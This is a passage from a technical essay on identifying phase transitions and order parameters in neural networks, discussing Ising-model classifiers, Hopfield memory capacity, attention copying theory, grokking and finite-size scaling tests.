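where $\gamma$ is positive and much larger than $|\lambda|$. Because $s$ relaxes quickly, it stays close to the value at which $ds/dt=0$, which is $u^2/\gamma$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx \lambda u - \frac{u^3}{\gamma}.$$

The variable $u$ decays to zero if $\lambda$ is negative and settles at $\pm\sqrt{\lambda\gamma}$ if $\lambda$ is positive. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\gamma=1$, $u$ changes over roughly 100 units of time and ends at 0.1 or $-0.1$, while $s$ adjusts within about one unit and ends at 0.01. In a laser, the slow variable is the strength of the light wave and the fast variables describe the atoms.

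The equation for $u$ describes motion down the slope of $-\lambda u^2/2 + u^4/4\gamma$, which has the same form as Landau's free energy without a field. But this system has only two variables and no large-size limit, so it undergoes a bifurcation rather than a phase transition. Conversely, an order parameter in Landau's sense need not be slow. When Lavie and colleagues projected training runs onto $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_G$, the paths did not follow the slope of the free energy, because the optimizer updates the weights. To show that a variable is an order parameter of training in Haken's sense, one would have to disturb the other variables and show that they quickly return to values set by the slow one.

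### Evidence that is not enough

A variable can predict the phase almost perfectly without being the order parameter. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, trained networks to classify configurations of the two-dimensional Ising model by phase. Spins in this model interact only with their nearest neighbours. The 28 × 28 lattices came from temperatures below 1.6 or above 2.9, on either side of the critical temperature of about 2.269. One network could only average a function of single spins, and its output depended on the magnetization, which is the order parameter. Another could average a function of neighbouring pairs, and its output depended on the energy. The energy-based network had a loss of about $10^{-7}$ on new configurations, compared with 0.19 for the magnetization-based network and 0.69 for random guessing.

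Wetzel and Scherzer count both quantities as defining the transition, because the temperature derivatives of both diverge at $T_c$. The energy, however, is nonzero in both phases and passes continuously through about $-1.41$ per spin at the transition, so we can infer the phase from it only if we already know this value. Test accuracy in a neural network calls for similar caution, because many variables change as a network trains or receives more data, and these will correlate with accuracy whether they govern the change, result from it or only accompany it.

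A steep rise in a variable is also weak evidence that it is an order parameter. Hu, Singh and Scalettar (2017), in *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning*, simulated a magnet whose spins can be $+1$, $-1$ or 0 (an empty site). Neighbouring occupied sites raise the energy, so occupied sites tend to form a chessboard pattern as the magnet cools. A measure of this pattern rises sharply near $T=0.8$, where the heat capacity peaks. Neither the pattern nor the peak grows with the lattice, so this is a crossover rather than a phase transition. When Hu, Singh and Scalettar added a weak coupling between next-nearest neighbours, a peak near $T=0.17$ did grow with lattice size, as it should at a phase transition.

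Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a data set varies most. Hu and colleagues applied it to the ordinary Ising model, using 10,000 configurations at each of 40 temperatures. The leading direction gives every spin nearly the same weight, so the projection onto it is proportional to the magnetization. In the model with empty sites, the raw spins produced no dominant component, because positive and negative spins cancelled. Squaring the spins produced one, but it measured only the share of occupied sites, which falls from two thirds to below one half on cooling. The chessboard pattern appeared in the second component. The leading component therefore depends on how the data are encoded, and it may have nothing to do with a phase transition.

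### Several order parameters, or none

A transition can have more than one valid order parameter. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, the magnetization of every second spin works as well as that of all the spins. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (Weinmann and Klopotek, 2026) describes the absolute magnetization as one of many properties that can define the Ising transition. *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions* (Wetzel, 2017) accepts a learned variable as an order parameter if it corresponds one-to-one with the known order parameter and preserves the discontinuities in its derivatives.

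The choice of order parameter affects the critical exponents. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, $m$ and $m^3$ distinguish the phases equally well, but $m$ grows as the square root of the distance from $T_c$, while $m^3$ grows as that distance to the power 3/2. An exponent measured on a learned variable can be compared with a textbook value only if the variable is proportional to the standard order parameter when both are small.

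Other transitions have no local order parameter, meaning one that averages quantities from small regions of the system. In the two-dimensional XY model, each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane. The magnetization of an infinite lattice is zero at every positive temperature, yet the model has a transition, called the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition, at about $T=0.89$. The arrows can form vortices, points around which they make a full turn. Below the transition temperature, each vortex is paired with one that turns in the opposite direction, and above it the pairs separate.

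A simulation of this model can easily suggest an order parameter. On a 30 × 30 lattice, Hu and colleagues found that the length of the average arrow changes abruptly near the transition. At the transition temperature, this length falls in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the lattice's width, so the lattice must be 256 times as wide for the length to halve. Hu and colleagues also found that principal components of the arrows did not reveal the vortices. When they located the vortices first and supplied the positions as input, the leading component followed the number of vortices, but the plot looked more like a crossover than a transition.

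Some order parameters extend across the system. In SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified version of the theory of the strong nuclear force, the variables sit on the links of a lattice in space and time. The order parameter is the Polyakov loop, a product of link variables along a closed path that spans the time direction. Wetzel and Scherzer recovered it from a trained network, though their lattice had only two time steps, so each loop contained two links. If a transition in a neural network had an order parameter of this kind, one could miss it by examining only single neurons or their averages.

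### Symmetries of neural networks

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the function a network computes. A layer of 512 neurons, such as the widest one in the network for addition modulo 113, therefore has about $10^{1166}$ equivalent orderings. Random initialization makes them all equally likely, so neuron 17 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. Averaging a single neuron's weights over seeds can therefore hide structure that is present in every run.

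One remedy is a variable that stays the same under any reordering, such as the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the layer's activity or the sum of the squared weights. These can still change under other symmetries. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of such a neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but generally changes both the eigenvalues and the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay discourages such imbalances between incoming and outgoing weights but doesn't strictly rule them out.

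The other remedy is to measure the overlap with a reference, such as a stored pattern in a Hopfield network or the correct copying pattern $G^*$ in Lavie and colleagues' model. When the correct solution is unknown, one can match the neurons of two trained networks as well as possible and measure the overlap between the networks. Spin-glass physicists similarly compare two copies of a system that have the same couplings.

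The task itself can have symmetries. In addition modulo 113, multiplying all the numbers by the same nonzero constant keeps every sum correct but permutes the 56 frequencies the network can use. Networks trained from different seeds generally use different frequencies. The strength of one fixed frequency would therefore vary widely between runs that all generalize, while the combined strength of the few strongest frequencies in each run could be similar across them.

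The invariant variable $m^2$ has a positive average in every finite magnet, even above $T_c$, so one has to compare magnets of different sizes to find out whether the average tends to zero as size increases. The same holds for many invariant variables of a neural network.

### Networks trained on the Ising model

Physicists have trained neural networks on simulated magnets and compared the learned variables with the known order parameter. In *Machine learning phases of matter*, Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to tell the low-temperature phase of the two-dimensional Ising model from the high-temperature phase, using the individual spins as input. It classified 94% of new configurations correctly on a 10 × 10 lattice and up to 99% on a 40 × 40 lattice. After training on the square lattice, the network also located the transition on a triangular lattice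 at a temperature of 3.636, where the exact value is 3.641.

To explain how this works, Carrasquilla and Melko built a network by hand with three hidden neurons, each of which compares the magnetization with a threshold. They then trained a network of the same size on a 30 × 30 lattice, starting from random weights, and the total input to each hidden neuron became roughly a linear function of the magnetization, as in the hand-built version. *Smallest Neural Network to Learn the Ising Criticality* (2018) reports that a network with two hidden neurons locates the critical temperature about as accurately as one with 100. According to *Phase Transition Study meets Machine Learning* (2023), the temperature at which a trained classifier switches from one phase to the other extrapolates to 2.266 ± 0.002 for an infinite square lattice, close to the exact value of 2.269.

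Wetzel obtained a similar result without labels. He trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress each input into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, on 50,000 configurations of 28 × 28 Ising spins at temperatures from 0 to 5. When the network compressed each input to one number, that number was almost proportional to the magnetization. When it used two, the second stayed close to zero. For an antiferromagnet, the learned number followed the staggered magnetization. For a three-dimensional XY model with 14 sites along each side, Wetzel used two numbers, and their distance from the origin followed the length of the magnetization. Principal component analysis tracked the Ising magnetization slightly better than the autoencoder did, which is unsurprising because the magnetization is a sum of the inputs.

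Small changes to the training data can lead a network to learn a different variable. In *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, Suchsland and Wessel (2018) first trained a network with four hidden neurons on 50,000 configurations of 32 × 32 spins. It reached 98% accuracy, and its neurons responded to the magnetization. The training data lacked low-temperature configurations split into a domain of upward spins and a domain of downward spins, because the simulation method had not produced any, and the network misclassified all such configurations. When Suchsland and Wessel added them to the training data and used 16 neurons, accuracy was about 97%, but the neurons responded to large domains at particular places. Their activity was clearly related to the magnetization only where the magnetization was large.

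A classifier can succeed even without a phase transition. The two-dimensional Ising gauge theory has none at any positive temperature, but Carrasquilla and Melko trained a convolutional network that distinguished its zero-temperature states from its infinite-temperature states with 100% accuracy. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the lattice, and tests with altered configurations suggested that this one only checked whether small groups of neighbouring spins satisfied the constraints of the ground state.

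More recently, Weinmann and Klopotek trained autoencoders of various depths and widths on 300,000 configurations of 16 × 16 spins from temperatures around the transition. The networks learned the magnetization first and the energy later, but deep networks trained at moderate or high learning rates stalled before learning either. The variable that a representation tracks can therefore depend on when training stops.

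In *Attention to Order*, Özönder (2025) trained a separate transformer at each of 29 temperatures to fill in hidden spins on an 80 × 80 lattice. The loss after training rises sharply between $T=2.2$ and $T=2.3$, and the attention patterns change abruptly between 2.1 and 2.2. These changes locate the transition approximately, but Özönder used only one lattice size and did not compare the attention measure with the magnetization. The loss also doesn't show which variable the network used, because the network could guess a hidden spin from the overall magnetization or from its neighbours.

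Dou and Li (2026) did compare sizes in *Transformer-Based Characterization of Criticality in Directed Percolation*, training transformers on lattices 4 to 48 sites wide. Directed percolation is a lattice model in which activity spreads to neighbouring sites with probability $p$ or dies out. In the one-dimensional case, the classifier's outputs extrapolate to a critical probability of 0.6435, compared with an accepted value of 0.6447. Dou and Li also calculated an "attention center", the average time step to which the network attends. It rises more steeply near the critical point on larger lattices, and this rise extrapolates to a critical probability of 0.6409. However, activity also lasts longer when $p$ is higher, so the attention center would move to later times even if attention were perfectly uniform. Dou and Li state that the attention center is not an order parameter in the usual sense.

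In all of these experiments, the data come from a physical model, and any phase transition belongs to that model. A trained classifier has fixed weights, and its hidden variable measures the magnetization of whatever configuration it receives. The experiments show that a representation can encode another system's order parameter, but not that the network itself has phases or that the representation distinguishes them.

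The researchers also knew the right answer in advance. Carrasquilla and Melko, Suchsland and Wessel, and Dou and Li used the known transition to label their training data. As *Machine learning meets quantum physics* (2019) notes, supervised learning requires users to know the categories beforehand. *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model* (2024) likewise assumes that two phases exist and sets out to find the critical temperature. Learning by confusion relaxes this requirement by training a classifier repeatedly with different guesses for the boundary and choosing the guess at which it performs best.

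Wetzel's autoencoder needed no labels, but he chose a temperature range that included the transition and found the best number of compressed variables by trial. He could identify the learned variable by plotting it against the magnetization. Grokking and language models usually have no established set of phases, exact critical point or known order parameter to plot against. Even for modular addition, knowing the learned mechanism does not establish that networks at different training fractions are in different phases.

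## Networks whose transitions can be calculated

For a few networks, theorists can write down the probability of every state and calculate the phases from it, as they can for the Curie–Weiss magnet. The oldest example is the Hopfield network, which is closely related to that magnet.

### Recall in the Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has $N$ neurons $s_i$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and stores $K$ patterns. Pattern $\mu$ assigns the value $\xi_i^\mu=\pm1$ to neuron $i$. The connection between two neurons is stronger the more often the patterns give them equal values, and the energy is lowest when strongly connected neurons agree:

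$$J_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu, \qquad E = -\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}s_is_j.$$

The overlap with pattern $\mu$ is

$$m_\mu = \frac1N\sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i.$$

The overlap $m_\mu$ equals 1 when the network's state matches pattern $\mu$ exactly and is close to zero when the state is uncorrelated with the pattern. Apart from a constant, the energy is $-\frac N2\sum_\mu m_\mu^2$.

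With a single stored pattern, this is the energy of the Curie–Weiss magnet with $J=1$ and no field, with the overlap in place of the magnetization. Everything calculated for the magnet therefore applies to the network. Temperature corresponds to randomness in the neurons' updates. The network recalls the pattern below $T=1$, and its overlap at $T=0.9$ is 0.525. The field conjugate to the overlap is a weak push on every neuron toward its value in the pattern.

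Storing many patterns adds interference. If a network stores $K=\alpha N$ random patterns, where $\alpha$ is called the load, and its state exactly matches one of them, each neuron receives an input of 1 toward its correct value, plus random interference from the other patterns with standard deviation $\sqrt\alpha$. At a load of 0.138, this standard deviation is 0.37, and about 0.4% of the neurons receive a net input of the wrong sign. When these neurons flip, they add to the interference, which may flip others. The network still recalls the pattern if this cascade stops early.

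Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky worked out when it does, by averaging the free energy over random patterns and letting $N$ go to infinity at a fixed load. At zero temperature, one can reduce their equations for recall to

$$\sqrt{2\alpha} = \frac{\operatorname{erf}(y)}{y} - \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}e^{-y^2}, \qquad m = \operatorname{erf}(y),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as $y$ increases from zero. The right-hand side of the equation for $\alpha$ has a maximum of about 0.525 near $y=1.51$. A higher load than $0.525^2/2\approx0.138$ therefore leaves no solution with a positive overlap. Up to that point recall is very good. The overlap is 0.998 at a load of 0.10 and still 0.967 at the limit, where only 1.6% of the neurons are wrong. Anyone who followed the quality of recall as patterns were added would see little sign of the coming collapse.

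The retrieval states have the lowest free energy only up to a load of about 0.05, well below the collapse at 0.138. Above 0.05, the lowest free energy is that of spin-glass states, in which the neurons are frozen in an arrangement that matches no single pattern. The retrieval states remain metastable, and remain attractors of the network's dynamics, until they lose their stability at 0.138, much as a magnet at $T=0.9$ does in an opposing field of 0.0215. A memory test starts the network near a stored pattern, so it detects this loss of stability but misses the equilibrium transition at 0.05. The apparent location of a transition in a trained network may also depend on where the runs start.

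The overlap alone also cannot separate all the phases, because it is zero in both the spin-glass phase and the paramagnetic phase, where noise keeps the neurons changing. To tell these two apart, physicists average each neuron's activity over time, square that average, and then average the squares over all neurons. This gives another order parameter, which is positive in the spin-glass phase, where the neurons are frozen, and zero in the paramagnetic phase.

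The calculation makes one approximation, replica symmetry, which treats all pairs of copies of the network that store the same patterns as equally similar. This is slightly wrong at zero temperature, but the error has little effect on the calculated capacity.

### Simulations of an associative memory

A calculation for very large networks is more convincing if the behavior of finite networks approaches its predictions. Barra, Durante and colleagues made this comparison in *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) for a more elaborate relative of the Hopfield network. It has three layers, each with its own version of every pattern, and connections between the layers help one layer recall what another has recognized. The network receives only noisy copies of the patterns, 30 of each in this test.

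An operation that Barra and colleagues call dreaming then reduces the interference between patterns. It multiplies each component of the couplings by $(1+t)/(1+t\lambda)$, where $t$ is the dreaming time and $\lambda$ measures how strongly that component contributes to correlations between the patterns. After a long time, a component with $\lambda=2$ is roughly halved and one with $\lambda=0.5$ is roughly doubled.

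Barra and colleagues derived equations for the order parameters of an infinite network and then simulated networks of several sizes with the same settings. As the load increases, the overlap falls, and it falls more steeply in larger networks. The quantity $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$, which is proportional to the susceptibility in equilibrium, has a peak near the critical load that grows with $N$. Their third measure is the Binder cumulant,

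$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

The Binder cumulant of the overlap is 2/3 if the overlap always has the same magnitude, and zero if the overlap is normally distributed around zero. As the network gets larger, the cumulant moves toward 2/3 in the phase with recall and toward zero in the phase without, so curves for different sizes should cross near the transition. In the simulations, they cross at roughly the same load.

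These results are good evidence that the loss of recall sharpens into a phase transition, especially since the infinite-size curve comes from a separate calculation. They are weaker evidence of what kind of transition it is. Barra and colleagues interpret the growing peak as a sign of a critical point, but the peak also grows at a first-order transition. If some runs recall the pattern and others fail completely, the variance of the overlap stays above zero as $N$ grows, so $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$ grows in proportion to $N$. Since recall in the original Hopfield network ends with a jump, one would want to rule out a first-order transition before assigning critical exponents.

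### How an attention layer learns to copy

In a Hopfield network, a known formula sets the connections, and the neurons' states fluctuate. In the theory of Lavie and colleagues, the connections are uncertain, and the data determine which values are probable. The theory concerns part of an induction head, a mechanism that transformers use to continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. This requires an earlier layer in which each position copies information from the preceding one.

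Lavie and colleagues study that copying step alone. The input is a sequence of $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$, and the correct output at each position is the preceding token. The network has one layer and one attention head. It calculates a score for every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights, which form the attention matrix $G$. In the usual softmax attention, the weights a position gives to the others are positive and sum to 1. In linear attention, which theorists often use as a simplification, the weights are the scores divided by $L$.

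The calculation starts from random weights with a normal distribution and asks how probable each attention matrix is after the network has seen $P$ training sequences. If the network is very wide, the similarities between its internal token vectors stop fluctuating, and the attention scores also follow a normal distribution. Lavie and colleagues then average over all possible output weights, which gives the probability of the correct outputs for each $G$. Combining the two yields

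$$p(G\mid\text{data}) \propto e^{-S(G)}, \qquad S(G) \approx S_{\text{prior}}(G) + S_{\text{data}}(G).$$

The function $S$, called the action, corresponds to $Nf/T$ in the magnet. The prior term is large for attention matrices that random weights rarely produce, and the data term is large for matrices that make the correct outputs improbable. More data gives the data term more weight, so the amount of data can act as a control parameter.

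The next step replaces the matrix with the two coefficients introduced earlier, $\hat c_1$ for evenly spread attention and $\hat c_G$ for copying. The action then becomes $\chi L$ times a function of these two numbers. Because $\chi L$ is large (it is the number called $\Lambda$ above), the most probable attention matrix lies at the lowest point of this function.

For linear attention, reversing the signs of all the attention weights and output weights leaves the output unchanged. The landscape is therefore symmetric, with $(\hat c_1,\hat c_G)$ and $(-\hat c_1,-\hat c_G)$ equally probable. With very little data, the only minimum is at zero, and the attention layer contributes nothing. As $P$ grows, the landscape flattens in the direction of $\hat c_1$ and the minimum splits in two, as in Landau's expansion for a magnet. This is a continuous transition to a network that attends evenly to the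 whole sequence. The output of such a network depends on how often each token appears in the sequence, but not on which token came last.

Copying develops later and without a second transition. The action contains terms that mix $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_G$, so reversing the sign of only one of them changes the action. Once $\hat c_1$ is nonzero, these terms push $\hat c_G$ away from zero, like a weak field acting on a magnet. Without them, $\hat c_G$ could stay at zero until a second symmetry broke. Attention instead shifts gradually from the whole sequence to the preceding token, in a crossover. The two stages appear as separate plateaus in the loss, so the loss curve alone might suggest two phase transitions.

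Softmax attention behaves differently because its weights must sum to 1, which leaves only one free coefficient, and must be positive, which removes the sign symmetry. Without data, the network attends evenly to all positions. To copy, it has to give the preceding token a higher score than the others. With 25 tokens, a score advantage of 1 raises the attention on that token only from 4% to 10%, while an advantage of 3 raises it to 46% and one of 5 to 86%. The prior term penalizes the square of the advantage from the start, but the data term hardly improves until the advantage is large. The landscape can therefore have one minimum near even attention and another near copying, with a barrier between them. At about 300 training sequences the two minima become equally deep, and the most probable attention matrix jumps from one to the other. This jump is a first-order transition, as Landau's expansion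 would lead us to expect when there is no symmetry.

Lavie and colleagues also calculate how the amounts of data depend on the size of the task:

| | What changes | Data required grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Continuous transition to even attention | $V^2$ |
| Linear attention | Crossover to copying | $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ |
| Softmax attention | First-order transition to copying | $L\ln^2 L$ |

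These formulas matter when comparing sequence lengths. The number of training sequences $P$ at which the softmax transition occurs changes as $L$ grows, so one has to plot results against $P/(L\ln^2L)$ to see whether the transition sharpens at a fixed point.

### Two ways of checking the copying theory

An optimizer may not find the most probable attention matrix, so Lavie and colleagues compared the calculation with networks trained in two ways. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds random noise to gradient descent so that, given enough time, it samples networks in proportion to their posterior probability. Adam, a standard optimizer, is designed only to reduce the loss.

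Both agreed well with the predicted coefficients. In the softmax case, the copying coefficient jumped at the predicted point, and maps of the loss for many combinations of $P$ with $L$ or $V$ followed the predicted boundary. This is stronger evidence than a steep curve at one setting, because the formula has to predict the transition's position correctly across a range of tasks.

For linear attention, the formula puts the first transition at about 23 training sequences, but the description of the experiments puts it at about 100. Some Adam runs with linear attention ended in local minima, and the comparison includes only those that reached the lowest minimum. With softmax attention, every run reached the lowest minimum. This is a little surprising for a first-order transition, because a metastable state can trap a system that starts in it. But the optimizer moves through the full space of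 weights, so a barrier in the one-coefficient landscape need not block it.

Near the crossover, the Langevin samples fluctuated strongly and temporarily showed attention patterns that $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_G$ cannot describe. Order parameters should determine the rest of the attention matrix, but these two coefficients don't in that range.

The theory covers one layer, one head and tokens chosen independently at random. It also assumes that the network is trained directly to output the preceding token. Language models learn to copy only because copying helps them predict the next token, and they need a second layer to use what they copy. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer transformer as the natural next step, partly because the second layer might change the kind of transition. Their calculation replaces the particular training set with an average over all possible sequences, which is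 accurate only if the assumed noise is large compared with the network's errors.

Induction heads appear abruptly in language models during training, while the calculated jump occurs between networks trained on different amounts of data. Other theorists have calculated that a simplified transformer forms an induction head in two stages, whose durations grow as $L$ and $L^2$. Lavie and colleagues identify these with the two stages of linear attention, but note that such timescales would look the same for a phase transition and a crossover.

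### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, apply a related method to networks with one hidden layer. In their simpler example, the network has to learn a function that depends on the input $x$ only through its projection onto one direction $w^*$:

$$y = z + \epsilon\,(z^3-3z), \qquad z = w^*\cdot x, \qquad \epsilon=-0.3.$$

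The linear part is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. The order parameter is the overlap $\Phi=w\cdot w^*$ between a hidden neuron's incoming weights $w$ and the relevant direction $w^*$. Each neuron has its own value, so a single network gives a distribution of values.

In the limit that Rubin and colleagues consider, the neurons affect each other only through the error that the whole network still makes. In this respect they resemble the spins of the Curie–Weiss magnet. The action for one neuron is then the input dimension $d$ times a function of $\Phi$, whose shape depends on

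$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $N$ the number of hidden neurons, $\sigma^2$ the noise and $\sigma_a^2$ the scale of the output weights. When $u$ is small, the only important minimum is at $\Phi=0$, and no neuron singles out the relevant direction. At $u\approx30.2$, minima near $\Phi=+1$ and $\Phi=-1$ become equally deep.

Only some of the neurons now move to the new minima, because if all of them did, the remaining error would shrink and these minima would lose their advantage. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing steam in a closed container, where some of it condenses into droplets while the rest remains vapour. As $u$ increases further, the share of specialized neurons grows until no neurons remain near zero.

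To test this, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks with different initial weights and training sets, using noisy gradient descent until the networks reached equilibrium. The smallest networks had 700 hidden neurons, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 training examples. They increased all three together, adjusting the noise and the output weights as the theory requires. As the networks grew, the cubic part of the output developed an increasingly sharp onset near $\sigma^2=0.18$, where $u$ is about 30.2, and the distribution of overlaps came closer to the predicted one. This qualifies as a finite-size test, and the theory being tested predicts both where the transition occurs and the state on either side of it.

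The transition looks very different depending on which variable one measures. Positive and negative overlaps are equally common, so their average is zero in every phase and only their distribution shows the transition. The network's output depends on how many neurons have specialized. That number rises gradually from zero, so the output has a kink at the transition but no jump. Someone who measured only the error could reasonably conclude that the transition is continuous.

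The second example is modular addition, where the order parameter is the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's incoming weights. For a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and a modulus of 401, Rubin and colleagues calculate that specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist while the noise falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and that the error shrinks by 30% over this range. They add an unusual weight penalty involving sixth powers to make the frequencies independent of each other, but they report similar results for a more natural version.

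Neither calculation contains the delay that defines grokking. In modular addition, the training set is the entire table, so there are no unseen pairs. In the other example, the theory replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation removes the gap between training and test error, and they report that finite training sets show both the gap and the same specialization of neurons. The theory also describes networks in equilibrium, so it does not predict how long they take to get there. It explains how useful features can appear abruptly as the noise or the amount of data changes. A metastable state might also account for the delay, but that would need a separate calculation. According to Bi and colleagues, another line of work attributes grokking to slow, glass-like relaxation rather than a phase transition.

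### Grokking as a continuous transition in time

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, do calculate the delay, but their order parameter is the test error and their control parameter is training time. They start with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers in a data set with no examples in the gap between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The classifier has one parameter, a threshold $b$, which gradient descent moves smoothly toward its final value. While $b$ is above $\varepsilon$, the classifier gets all positive examples between $\varepsilon$ and $b$ wrong. Once $b$ enters the gap, the test error is exactly zero.

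For instance, suppose that $\varepsilon=1$ and that the threshold starts at 21 and approaches 0.7, following $b(t)=0.7+20.3e^{-t}$. If the smallest positive training example is 6, the training error reaches zero at $t=1.34$ and the test error at $t=4.21$. The grokking time is the difference between these two times. Just before the test error reaches zero, it is proportional to the time remaining, so the critical exponent is 1.

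The other model has examples spread evenly over two balls in $D$ dimensions, one for each class, and the classifier is a plane that rotates into the gap between them. Shortly before the plane stops cutting into the balls, the test error is proportional to the volume of the thin cap it cuts off, which gives an exponent of $(D+1)/2$. Typical training sets produce almost no delay in either model, so Žunkovič and Ilievski had to choose training examples unusually far from the class boundary to get a pronounced one.

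They compare the infinite number of test examples to the infinite number of particles in statistical physics. This seems to me a weak account of collective behaviour, because test examples do not influence one another or the classifier.

The threshold moves smoothly throughout. The test error has a kink only because the data have a sharp edge, and if the density of examples fell off gradually, the kink would smooth out. Žunkovič and Ilievski show that the exponent depends on how the data are distributed at that edge. The exponent is a property of the task's geometry, so a match with an exponent from physics would not place the network in a universality class.

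A less artificial task is to learn rule 30, a cellular automaton in which the next state of each cell depends on the cell and its two neighbours. A tensor network, a model built by multiplying many small arrays of numbers, converts each position and its surroundings into a list of features for a linear classifier. With fixed features that encode exactly the two neighbours, the test error jumps from 1/4 to zero, because there are only four combinations of neighbours. With randomly chosen features, the error falls continuously, with fitted exponents between 0.72 and 0.86. The kind of transition therefore depends on the features, even for the same rule.

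When Žunkovič and Ilievski also trained the features, grokking became typical and no longer required unusual training sets. The fitted exponents ranged from about 2.0 to 2.8 without regularization and from 0.6 to 1.1 with it, whereas the exponents in the solvable models don't depend on regularization. The fits use curves averaged over roughly 1,000 runs, each shifted in time so that its test error first reaches zero at the same moment. Because this shift guarantees a common end point, the averaged curve is not independent evidence that one exists.

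Rubin and colleagues find a first-order transition in grokking when they vary the noise and track the weights of individual neurons. Žunkovič and Ilievski find a continuous transition when they track the error over training time. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies vary and measure different quantities.

### What an ordinary trained network lacks

The Hopfield calculation and the theories of Lavie and Rubin and their colleagues all start from a known probability distribution over states. Ordinary training generally doesn't provide one, because it usually stops after a fixed number of steps and its randomness comes from the order of the examples. Agreement with Adam in the copying task is encouraging, but it is an experimental result that would need to be checked again for any other task.

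The order parameter in these theories also comes from a solution that the theorist already knows, such as the stored pattern, the correct attention matrix or the direction $w^*$. The data are easy to analyze too, consisting of random patterns, independent tokens, normally distributed inputs or a complete addition table. Natural text has correlations at many scales, and nobody can write down the attention matrix that a language model should learn from it.

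Finally, each limit requires several quantities to change together. In Rubin and colleagues' theory of modular addition, doubling the modulus goes with 16 times as many hidden neurons, a quarter of the noise and a quarter of the output-weight scale. If one doubles the modulus and changes nothing else, the quantity that drives the transition,

$$u=\frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4},$$

becomes four times as large (here $P$ is the modulus). The larger network may then be in a different phase simply because the control parameter has changed. For copying, the large number is $\chi L$, so adding neurons to a network that is already wide does not make the transition sharper. Developers who scale up language models choose width, depth, data and learning rate for performance and cost, and no existing theory identifies a combination that would keep such a model at a fixed distance from a transition.

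## Testing for a transition in trained networks

Nobody can calculate the free energy of an ordinary trained network, so researchers have to look for a phase transition by experiment. They train networks of several sizes and check whether the change between two regimes becomes sharper as the size grows. Physicists developed this method, called finite-size scaling, for systems such as simulated magnets.

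### Choices that come before the tests

An experimenter has to choose a control parameter, a size variable, an ensemble of runs and a variable to measure. The control parameter should be something that stays fixed during a run, such as the weight decay or the training fraction. The size variable could be the width of the network, the amount of data, the length of the input or the size of the task. Bi and colleagues chose the modulus $p$. They argue that widening the network changes the model, whereas raising the modulus keeps the model the same and enlarges the problem. They use only prime moduli, because addition modulo a composite number contains addition modulo smaller numbers. For example, the multiples of 10 add modulo 100 just as the digits 0 to 9 add modulo 10.

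The amount of data can be the control parameter or the size variable, but not both in one experiment. Lavie and colleagues used it as the control parameter. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) used it as the size variable and varied the dropout rate, the share of neurons switched off at random. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) studied a network simple enough to calculate where its transition lies, so their work can be used to check the method.

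| Study | Control parameter | Size variable | Runs per setting | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Step size | Dimensions of the weight matrix | Many random initial matrices | Overlap with the correct direction |
| Bi and colleagues | Training fraction | Modulus | 50 seeds, one data split | Spectral contrast |
| *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* | Training epoch | Modulus | 30 seeds, each with its own split | Squared weight norm |
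| Pan and colleagues | Dropout rate | Number of training images | 20 runs | Test loss |
| *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* | Training epoch | Number of weights | 6 seeds | Growth exponent of "avalanches" |

Ideally, researchers make all four choices before they see any results. With a dozen candidate variables and several definitions of size, some combination will probably look like a transition by chance.

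### What a seed ensemble measures

A magnet at a fixed temperature keeps moving between arrangements of its spins and, given enough time, visits each with a known probability. A network's weights stop changing when training ends, so comparing networks trained from different random seeds shows how much the outcome varies between runs, not how much a single system fluctuates.

In equilibrium, the fluctuations of the magnetization determine its susceptibility, which is its response to a weak field, but no such theorem covers a set of training runs. If the final value of the measured variable depends only on a run's initial weights, the variance over seeds may be large even though a weak perturbation of a trained network barely changes that value. To check whether the variance is related to the response, one has to measure the response too, for example by adding a small multiple of the variable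 to the loss and retraining.

The division into training and test data adds a second source of variation. It is random but stays fixed during a run, like the couplings of a spin glass, and physicists call this quenched disorder. If both the seed and the split vary, the total variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \big\langle \mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(m)\big\rangle_{\text{split}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{split}}\big(\langle m\rangle_{\text{seed}}\big).$$

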